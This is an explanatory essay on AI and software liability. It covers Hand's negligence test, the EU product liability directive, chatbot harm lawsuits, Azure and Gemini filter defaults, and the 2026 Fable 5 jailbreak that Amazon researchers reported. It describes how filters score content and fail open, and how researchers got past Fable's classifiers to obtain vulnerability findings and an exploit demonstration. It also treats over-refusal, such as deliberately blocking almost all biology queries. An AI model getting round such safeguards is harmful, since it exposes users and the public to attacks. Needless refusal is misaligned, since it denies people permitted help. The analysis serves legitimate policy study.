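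The third obstacle is proving cause. The cause of Delta's computer crash is known, but other airlines recovered faster, so CrowdStrike can argue that Delta's own systems caused much of the loss. Cause is harder to prove after a break-in. A Snowflake customer whose data criminals stole in 2024 could blame Snowflake for not requiring a second login step, but Snowflake could blame the customer for not turning one on, and both could blame the thieves. Courts are also wary of making one party pay for another's crime. When criminals exploited a flaw in a Progress Software product and exposed the data of some 40 million people, the company at first paid nothing for its customers' losses, although Dark Reading's *Software Security* noted that a class action was pending.

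People harmed by a software failure may have to sue someone other than the vendor if they have no contract with it. Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and a judge has ruled that Delta must face their class action over refunds.

### Proposals for a minimum standard and a safe harbour

The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would make vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and would stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. A safe harbour would protect vendors from liability if they followed stated practices. According to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, the safe harbour would draw on current guidance, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and would change as tools improved.

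Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, argues that guidance of this kind is too vague to decide lawsuits, because it describes how a vendor should work and not how safe the product has to be. Any court would still face the question "How buggy is too buggy?" Dempsey's answer has three parts, which *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes as three groups of flaws:

- **Flaws that any vendor should have found and fixed.** These fall below a minimum standard, and the vendor is liable for them.
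- **Flaws that are very hard to find.** A vendor that followed good development practices is safe from liability for these.
- **Flaws in between.** A court decides whether the product was defective, as courts already do for cars and household goods.

Dempsey would build the minimum standard from a list of common software weaknesses that the nonprofit MITRE keeps under a government contract. The list includes default passwords and insecure default settings, so a router shipped with a shared password could fall below the minimum even if its maker had a good development process. AI companies have no comparable list of the requests a safety filter must block, and agreeing on one would be much harder.

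Resilient Cyber notes that software liability is known as the "third rail" of cybersecurity policy. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett et al., 2024) surveyed 123 articles from the decades-long debate. Techdirt objects that the government would in effect be telling people how to write code, which may be unconstitutional. This objection has less force against Dempsey's minimum standard, which lists flaws to avoid but lets vendors choose how to avoid them.

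A more serious worry for industry is that one mistake in a popular program can hurt thousands of companies at once. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, caused about $10 billion in losses. Most commentators accept that some errors are inevitable, so making vendors pay for all of them could bankrupt careful companies along with careless ones.

Reformers have mostly tried to limit what vendors would owe by making them liable only for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers slipped the NotPetya malware into accounting software from Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company that almost certainly couldn't have stopped them. Musser points out the oddity that most current proposals could make Linkos liable but not CrowdStrike, because no attacker was involved in CrowdStrike's case, even though commentators largely agree that it cut corners. Musser adds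 that vendors would have a reason to rush out buggy patches for low-risk vulnerabilities.

Musser would instead limit who can sue. Developers would owe a duty of care to people who have a contract or near-contractual relationship with them, much as lawyers are liable to their clients for malpractice. That would help Delta but not its passengers. The rule would also work poorly for a chatbot if the person at risk is a patient who has never dealt with the model's developer, although ordinary negligence law already covers physical injury.

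Congress has not passed any of these proposals, and the current administration has moved away from them. A safe harbour would need a standard record of good practice, and the administration made the closest thing vendors had to one optional when it withdrew the attestation requirement in January 2026.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

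Under the directive, software counts as a product however people get it, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A chatbot that people use only through a browser is generally outside the Cyber Resilience Act but inside the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer also remains responsible for behaviour the product learns later, and for missing safety updates while it can still supply them. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, failing to prevent it counts against the product, which could matter to a company that sells safety filters.

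Suppose the clinic's chatbot tells a patient to double a dose of heart medicine, and the patient is hospitalised as a result. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and filter settings, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. From December 2027, such rules could include the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to ship secure defaults.

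The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The company might also argue that the chatbot's answer was only information. According to the EU directive's preamble, product liability should not cover the content of digital files, such as e-books. A chatbot is a running program, not a file, so the patient probably has the better argument, but courts will have to decide.

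The directive covers only certain losses, and only people can claim for them, not companies:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from a chatbot's bad advice | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if doctors recognise and certify it |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Work files that an AI agent deletes | No |
| Savings that a payment agent sends to the wrong person | No |
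| Private messages that leak | No, though data protection law may help |
| An airline's losses from an outage | No |

Delta would therefore have had no claim in Europe either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for financial losses, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear any losses an agent causes. For many agents, financial loss is the most likely harm. The EU's rules go further than US law in one respect, because no contract can limit an injured person's claim.

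EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by about August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament has since passed a law, on 8 October, but Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four of the 27 countries are therefore ready. Elsewhere, injured people will generally have to rely on the old national rules until their parliaments act.

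The national laws won't be identical. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list Germany among the countries that excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland's draft has no such defence. The defence could be important for AI companies, which often can't predict how a model will behave. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will show when a software fault leads to compensation.

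### Is it negligent to ship a filter switched off?

In the United States, a person who sues for negligence does have to prove carelessness. Many courts use a test from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. CrowdStrike could have sent its update to 1% of customers first. If that had cost $1 million (an invented figure), it would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a $10 billion outage was just over 1 in 10,000. But the burden also includes a security risk, because customers who wait for an update remain exposed to new attacks.

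Suppose a provider's model powers health chatbots with a million users. All the figures in this example are invented except the last. Without a filter, two users in a million suffer a serious injury each year, at an average loss of $5 million, so the expected annual loss is $10 per user. The filter prevents 60% of that loss, or $6 per user, and costs 50 cents per user, including the cost of blocking harmless questions by mistake. Deployers turn the filter on for 10% of users if it is off by default, but keep it on for 94% if it is on by default, a rate taken from the share of Microsoft's free customers who kept its security defaults.

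| | Shipped off | Shipped on |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the filter | 100,000 | 940,000 |
| Cost of the filter | $50,000 | $470,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $600,000 | $5,640,000 |
| Expected harm that remains | $9,400,000 | $4,360,000 |

Enabling the filter by default costs $420,000 more than shipping it disabled and prevents $5.04 million more harm. A provider that ships it disabled would fail Hand's test by a wide margin, even though every deployer could have enabled it.

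The result depends on the chance of injury. If it were one in six million, the extra harm prevented would also be about $420,000, and at any lower chance, shipping with the filter off would pass. Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of most AI harms, so a real trial would probably depend on experts' estimates. The cost of wrongly blocked questions is just as uncertain, and could be far more than 50 cents per user if the filter kept people from getting useful medical advice.

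### Who pays if the deployer turns the filter off

Suppose the filter is on by default, and a group of clinics with 50,000 patients turns it off because patients complain about blocked questions. On the same figures, the clinics save $25,000 a year but add $300,000 of expected harm, so they have been careless. Suppose also that a $2,000 review of the clinics' request would have given the provider a one in ten chance of stopping the change. The review would have prevented $30,000 of expected harm, so the provider may have been careless too. A court could divide the blame between the clinics and the provider, though the clinics knew their patients and made the choice.

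Under the EU directive, the clinic group counts as the manufacturer if the chatbot carries its name, whether or not it changed the filter. The provider is also liable if its model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the clinics' design of the chatbot. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then settle how much each owes. The provider's contract with the clinics may affect those shares but not the patient's claim.

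A provider's liability also depends on who can change the filter and on what terms. Under the directive, a change that the manufacturer authorises is within its control. A provider that lets customers turn the filter off has arguably authorised them to do so. The provider has a stronger defence if a customer breaks the contract to get around a locked filter. A customer that substantially changes a product in this way and then supplies it can become its manufacturer.

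Approval-only settings expose the provider to the most liability, because it has reviewed and approved each request. This gives it a good reason to vet applicants properly, but also a reason to turn away researchers and doctors with legitimate needs, since it bears some of the risk of approving them and little of the harm from refusing them. A safe harbour for providers that follow a stated vetting procedure could reduce this problem.

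### Lawsuits over harm to young users

American courts have started to consider whether a chatbot is a product. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, so liability might reach a company further up the supply chain.

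This distinction helps people who sue over defaults. A missing age check or a filter that is off by default is a design choice that a court can judge without ruling on what a chatbot may say. But the decision came early in the case and does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

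The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on such conversations before his death. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Under Hand's test, that defence is weak if the safeguards are easy to get around, because a company should expect some distressed teenagers to do so. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some of them over harm to adults. At the start of 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

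Both companies changed their defaults after the first lawsuits. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls and began estimating users' ages, defaulting to the teenage version when it is unsure of a user's age. The lawsuits probably contributed, but regulators and journalists were also pressing the companies at the time.

### Bills and a withdrawn proposal

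In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would settle Conway's question by defining AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Turning off a filter with a switch the developer supplied might not count as either, and in that case the developer would have to defend its decision to offer the switch. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote.

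The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. In fault-based lawsuits, it would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume a causal link between the fault and the system's output. It could also have covered losses that the new product liability rules leave out, such as those from discrimination, where national law allows such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

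The European Parliament is divided over reviving AI liability legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members called for new rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, argued that the AI Act is enough. But regulation alone does not compensate people who are harmed. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers the gaps in a discussion with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

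In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a company like Hugging Face could not claim compensation for such a break-in. The directive also generally would not cover harm from a model that its developer had neither put on the market nor put into service. For this reason, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

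## Content filters on hosted models at Microsoft and Google

Two of the largest providers have made opposite choices about whether to turn on content filters by default, so whether it is careless to leave them off is a practical question. Microsoft's Azure service applies a filter to OpenAI's models unless the customer changes it, while Google's Gemini models come with a similar filter turned off.

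### How a filter decides

Both filters work similarly. When a deployer's app passes on a user's request, a classifier scores the request in several categories of harm, such as hate speech. If a score reaches the threshold, the service returns an error. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the classifier scores that too.

A "medium" threshold means different things at Microsoft and Google because their filters score different properties. Azure rates how severe the content is, from safe through low and medium to high. The Gemini API, Google's service for developers, rates how likely the content is to be harmful. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe.

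Google's platform for business customers, formerly called Vertex AI, uses both kinds of score by default. An example in Google's *Safety and content filters* shows how easily a filter can wrongly block an answer. The programmer tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At its strictest setting, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, even though the insults aren't aimed at a person. The answer scores 0.72 for probability and 0.31 for severity, both out of 1. Google classes both scores as medium, so the middle setting would have blocked the answer too.

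### Microsoft's filter starts on

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Azure blocks medium and high severity content by default in four categories, for both requests and answers. Other protections have their own defaults:

| Protection on Azure | Starts | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, sexual and self-harm filters | On, at medium | Approved customers only |
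| Jailbreak detection | On | Any customer |
| Detection of copyrighted text and public code | On | Any customer, though some may lose copyright cover from Microsoft |
| Detection of instructions hidden in documents | Off | Any customer can leave it off |
| Check of answers against source documents | Off | Any customer can leave it off |
| Filter for personal information | Off | Any customer can leave it off |

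Microsoft has tightened these defaults. Jailbreak and copyright detection were off by default in 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. By February 2025, both were on by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

The protection against hidden instructions is the one closest to ordinary security, since it stops an outsider from using the model against its user, but it is off by default. It works only if the deployer's software marks which parts of a request come from documents, so Microsoft can't simply switch it on for everyone.

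Any customer can raise the threshold for the four harm filters so that Azure blocks only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, customers can't currently become managed customers.

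Two posts on Microsoft's support forum show how the filters can affect small organisations. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a startup that handles sensitive data and had already set its filters to block only high severity content. Azure still blocked one of its prompts, even after the startup removed anything that could be misread. Microsoft then rejected the startup's application for modified filters, citing the reason "Unmanaged". Garcia Munoz (2024), in *Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, reported that a non-profit building chatbots about sexual and reproductive health had found in trials that some of its material triggered the filters.

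These reports come from only two customers, but they are consistent with Microsoft's written rules. Having a Microsoft account manager is a poor test of whether a customer needs the filter off or can be trusted without it. A health charity without an account manager may have an excellent reason to turn the filter off but no way to apply.

The Azure default also has gaps. It covers models "sold by Azure", except audio models such as Whisper. Azure also offers Anthropic's Claude models, but Microsoft classes them as non-Microsoft products, so they rely on Anthropic's own safeguards. For some other models in Azure's catalogue, the filter defaults to medium, but customers can turn it off with a toggle, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

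A filter can also fail while it is turned on. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through without it. The response then includes an error message, but the deployer's software has to check for it. Letting requests through unfiltered may suit a company that needs its chatbot to keep running, but the maker of a children's app would probably rather show no answer than an unchecked one.

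### Google's filter went from on to off

Google changed its default in stages:

| Period | Models | Default for adjustable filters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All Gemini models | Block medium and high probability |
| September 2024 | Two updated Gemini 1.5 models | Not applied |
| Gemini 2.0 | Newer stable models | Block none |
| Gemini 2.0 | All other models | Block medium and high probability |
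| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | Off |

"Block none" and "Off" both let everything through, but with "Block none" the filter still scores the content, so a deployer can use the scores for its own moderation. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends it for this purpose. With "Off", the deployer gets no scores and may never learn that its app is producing content the filter would have flagged. On the business platform, "Off" is the default and "Block none" is restricted to certain customers. It would make more sense to make "Block none" the default and restrict "Off".

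One of the two reasons Google has given for turning the filter off by default is developer choice. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced the change "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use case". The developer Simon Willison called it "a welcome change". But developers could already adjust the filter when it was on by default, so their need for a choice doesn't explain why the default should be off.

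The second reason is stronger. Google now says that the extra filters are off "due to the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model has learned in training to refuse harmful requests. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, provides some evidence for this. The 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests, so Google trained the 2.5 models to refuse less. That lowered some automated safety scores, but when Google's staff checked the flagged answers by hand, nearly all were false alarms or not serious. The lapses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction.

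Google made the model more willing to answer in the same generation for which content filters are now "Off" by default. That may well have been the right balance, but Google itself judged that few of the lapses were serious.

Customers could also miss the change, because any category a developer doesn't set follows the default for the model in use. If a developer built an app in early 2024 without setting the filters and later switched to a current model, the app would lose its filter. Google's documentation could add to the confusion, because one set of programming instructions for the business platform still gives medium as the default, and an earlier version of the Google developer guide gave both the old and new defaults on the same page.

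Microsoft's newer guide has a similar problem. It describes the low threshold as "least restrictive", although that setting blocks the most content. A deployer who relied on the label to reduce filtering would therefore increase it.

### What stays on

A Gemini model with its adjustable filters off still has its training to refuse harmful requests and a set of filters that no customer can change. On Google's business platform, these filters block child sexual abuse material and some personal information, such as financial account numbers.

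Google's guide for app developers also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that its built-in protections always cover. It doesn't make clear whether this protection comes from separate classifiers or from the model's training. The difference matters because a separate classifier may still catch a jailbreak that works on the model.

Azure also has safeguards beyond its content filters. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and Microsoft monitors use of the service for signs of abuse. Customers need approval to change that monitoring too.

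### A crime novelist's scene

Suppose a crime novelist drafts a murder scene in a writing app. If the company that sells the app has kept the default settings, the result depends on which model provider the company uses.

On Azure, Microsoft rates violent or graphic scenes in fiction as low severity if they don't glorify the violence, so a scene in which a detective finds a body should get through. But the medium level includes graphic violence of "medium intensity" and writing that blames the victim or shows the perpetrator in a positive light. If the murderer narrates the scene and enjoys it, the filter could well block it. If the novelist's request is mild enough to pass, the filter would act on the model's answer instead. In an app that displays text as the model writes it, the scene would then stop partway through.

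The company could fix this by raising the violence threshold to high, which needs no approval. Most crime fiction would then probably pass the filter, although Bell's experience suggests that some harmless text would still be blocked.

On Gemini, the adjustable filters are off, so the response depends on the model's training. Gemini would probably write either version of the scene, since Google trained recent models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Turning the filters on might not change much, because no adjustable category specifically covers violence. The closest is "dangerous" content, meaning content that promotes or enables dangerous activities. If the scene depicted the sexual abuse of a child, the locked filter should block it on any setting. If the novelist asked for a working recipe for the murderer's poison, both models should refuse, because a poisoner could use the instructions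 even if they were part of a story.

### How much a filter adds

There seems to be no public test that runs the same model with Azure's or Gemini's filter on and then off. The nearest recent test used a different filter and a much weaker model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter called Jev in front of a small open-weight model and sent it 970 test prompts:

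| | No filter | Filter on requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 17 of 720 (2.4%) |
| Safe prompts refused or not answered | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |

The filter prevented almost 97% of the harmful answers but made wrongful refusals nine times as common. Also checking some of the answers brought only modest gains, and these did not hold up consistently on prompts the researchers had kept out of the tuning.

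How good this trade is depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful (an invented figure) and an app gets 100,000 requests:

- harmful answers prevented: 100 × (73.2% − 2.4%) ≈ 71
- extra safe requests refused: 99,900 × (10.8% − 1.2%) ≈ 9,590

That is about 135 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The ratio would be much lower in ordinary use, because the safe prompts in this test were designed to look harmful, and most people's requests don't.

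The same calculation gives Google's argument some support, because as models get better at refusing harmful requests, a general filter prevents less harm while still refusing roughly as many safe requests. If a better-trained model answered only 2% of harmful requests by itself, and the filter caught the same share of those, the filter would prevent about two harmful answers instead of 71.

But the harmful answers that remain may matter most, since they include those people get by jailbreaking the model. Ahmed and Iyer (2025), both product managers at Google Cloud, describe the filters in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* as a defence that works independently of the model. They acknowledge that filters sometimes block harmless content, but recommend using them together with written instructions to the model. This advice is sensible, though it seems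 inconsistent with leaving the filter off by default.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) provides some evidence that content filters and the models behind them affect safety separately. It tested whether seven models included malicious content, such as links to scam sites, in the code they wrote. On prompts for which all seven produced code, the test detected no difference in safety between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Their results differed when the comparison also included requests that a content filter had blocked. A model can therefore appear safer partly because its filter is stricter.

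### Who should get which default

Deployers need very different filter settings. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* promotes the model as a tool for checking what people post online. A moderation company has to show the model hateful and violent posts, and a filter on requests would reject the posts the company most needs to check. For a school, a missing filter is the greater worry. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, a feature about classrooms and other uses, quotes a customer who called having the filter from the first day "a must-have".

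Both deployers can change an adjustable setting, but the moderation company will see errors within minutes of starting work, while the maker of a homework app may not realise that the filter is off until a child sees something harmful. This is a good reason for having adjustable filters start on, and for letting any deployer with a legitimate use turn them off without needing an account manager.

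Such a default would protect people from the apps they use and prevent some misuse, because someone typing into a homework app can't change its developer's settings. It would do little to stop someone who opens their own developer account and turns it off, so a rule against the most serious misuse has to apply to refusals trained into the model and filters that developers can't turn off.

A rule couldn't simply require filters "at medium", because Microsoft's medium refers to how severe the content is, while Google's usually refers to how likely it is to be harmful. The rule could instead require each provider to run a common set of harmful and harmless prompts through its default configuration and publish how many it answers and refuses. Ahmed and Iyer already advise customers to test their own settings this way. Providers would still need to know who the default is for, which they can't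 tell from a new account. They could ask at sign-up whether the customer is building, for example, a homework app or a moderation tool, and set the filter to match.

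## Claude Fable 5 and access to models with fewer safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that ordinary customers can't turn off. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those filters removed, went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Three days later the US government restricted both because researchers had got past Fable's filters, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Fable stayed offline until 1 July.

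### The two versions

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 12 companies whose systems run critical infrastructure, and later to about 40 more. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell to the public. Under the programme, called Project Glasswing, the companies were to fix the flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

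Anthropic released Fable 5 to sell that level of ability more widely. Its safety classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. If a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice, which is less disruptive than Azure's error message. Fable 5 costs the same as the version with fewer safeguards, so customers don't pay extra for the safeguards.

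At launch, Anthropic reported that, on average, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback. It acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests. Biologists were the most affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

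Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. That is encouraging, but the testing was limited for such a widely used product, since a thousand users could match it in about an hour. Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

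Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from business customers and those sent through other companies' services. Some attacks are spread over many requests and can be detected only by looking at the requests together. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log each time an employee viewed it.

One safeguard initially made Fable less effective for some work on developing frontier AI models, without notifying the user. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and thought this was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Anthropic soon replaced it with a visible fallback to an Opus model, and recorded the change in the 11 June changelog of its *System Card* (2026). The visible version is better for honest customers,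 who can't appeal a restriction they don't know about and might conclude that the model is bad at the task.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the subject came up almost by accident, on a call Jassy was having with White House officials about something else. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern.

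The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed people could strip away Fable's guardrails, WIRED reported (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, 2026). At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic did not comply.

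A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A senior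 official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* complained of the company's "recklessness". Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. They say that the first call included no details of the threat and that the company never refused to fix anything. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved Fable's release, and an official's claim that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. These claims could both be true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic refused to fix this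 one, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who have taken a side in the dispute.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law that the Commerce Department had never used in this way. Experts told Reuters that people access hosted models remotely, and that the export rules do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court ruled on them.

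### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the main worry was who might use the model. Officials could look at a list of Mythos users, but Fable was open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on its filters.

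Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

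Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company says it will also give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research.

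### What standard a safeguard has to meet

Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. This position is more reasonable than its critics allow. Anthropic itself had called models like Mythos too dangerous for the public, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. If Amazon could get past them within two days of the launch, someone else might soon have found a worse bypass.

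But no AI company knows how to build a filter that nobody can get past. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* points out that anyone who works closely with AI models knows this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. If every product fails the standard, a regulator can't use it to tell safer products from more dangerous ones.

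Anthropic prefers to judge a bypass by whether it gives people a dangerous ability that they couldn't get elsewhere. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so someone can get past the classifiers without gaining a dangerous ability. Anthropic argues that Amazon's researchers bypassed the classifiers but did not come close to gaining one.

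To support this, the company gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Moussouris said the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted.

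Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic shared it, and neither the report nor the NSA's review appears to be public. But on the available evidence, Anthropic is probably right that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do. The government's later behaviour fits that view. It lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, even though Anthropic still expected people to find others, so it did not insist on a filter that nobody could bypass.

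One weakness of Anthropic's standard is that it depends on what other companies sell. If a rival releases an equally capable model with poor filters, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in Fable no longer gives users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The least careful company could then lower the standard for all the others.

### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

When it brought Fable back, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

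| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

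Anthropic then turned the criteria into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. An assessor adds up the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the result, for instance if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

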